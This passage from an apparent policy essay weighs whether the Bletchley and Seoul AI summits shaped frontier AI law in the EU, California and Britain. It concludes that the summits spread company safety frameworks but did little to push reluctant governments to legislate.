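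The sequence of events fits this view quite well. Three companies had frameworks in May 2024, and twelve had them by the end of 2025. California's legislature could then describe frameworks as an industry best practice, which would have been harder when only three companies had them, and require large developers to publish and follow one. The EU Code also calls for a framework, with risk tiers and conditions for going ahead that closely resemble the structure agreed at Seoul.

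But lawmakers in the EU and California had started before the companies signed at Seoul, so the summit was mostly not the reason they decided to legislate. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, two months before Seoul, and the Act already contained the duties that the Code explains. In California, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, in February 2024. Seoul may still have influenced what these rules require.

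The opposing view is that summits replace law. A government that can announce commitments from sixteen companies has less need to pass a statute, and companies can cite their commitments as proof that a statute is unnecessary. Britain, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, is the best example. Sunak warned that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, criticised him for this and called for binding requirements. Labour promised them in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, but more than two years later Britain still has no frontier AI law.

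The summit commitments probably made the delay easier to defend, but they probably didn't cause it. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the new government feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. As minister, Kyle spoke of the need for humility and "statecraft" towards companies that outspend the British state on innovation. The government would have had that fear even without Bletchley or Seoul.

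The evidence favours a modest version of the first view. Summits have been fairly good at spreading a practice and standardising it, which helped legislators who already wanted a law. They have been poor at persuading reluctant governments to legislate, and have done little to make companies keep their promises once the host government loses interest. The clearest loss is the shared thresholds. Lawmakers in California and New York took the idea of a framework from existing practice, but they had no agreed threshold to adopt, and left the choice of thresholds to the companies.
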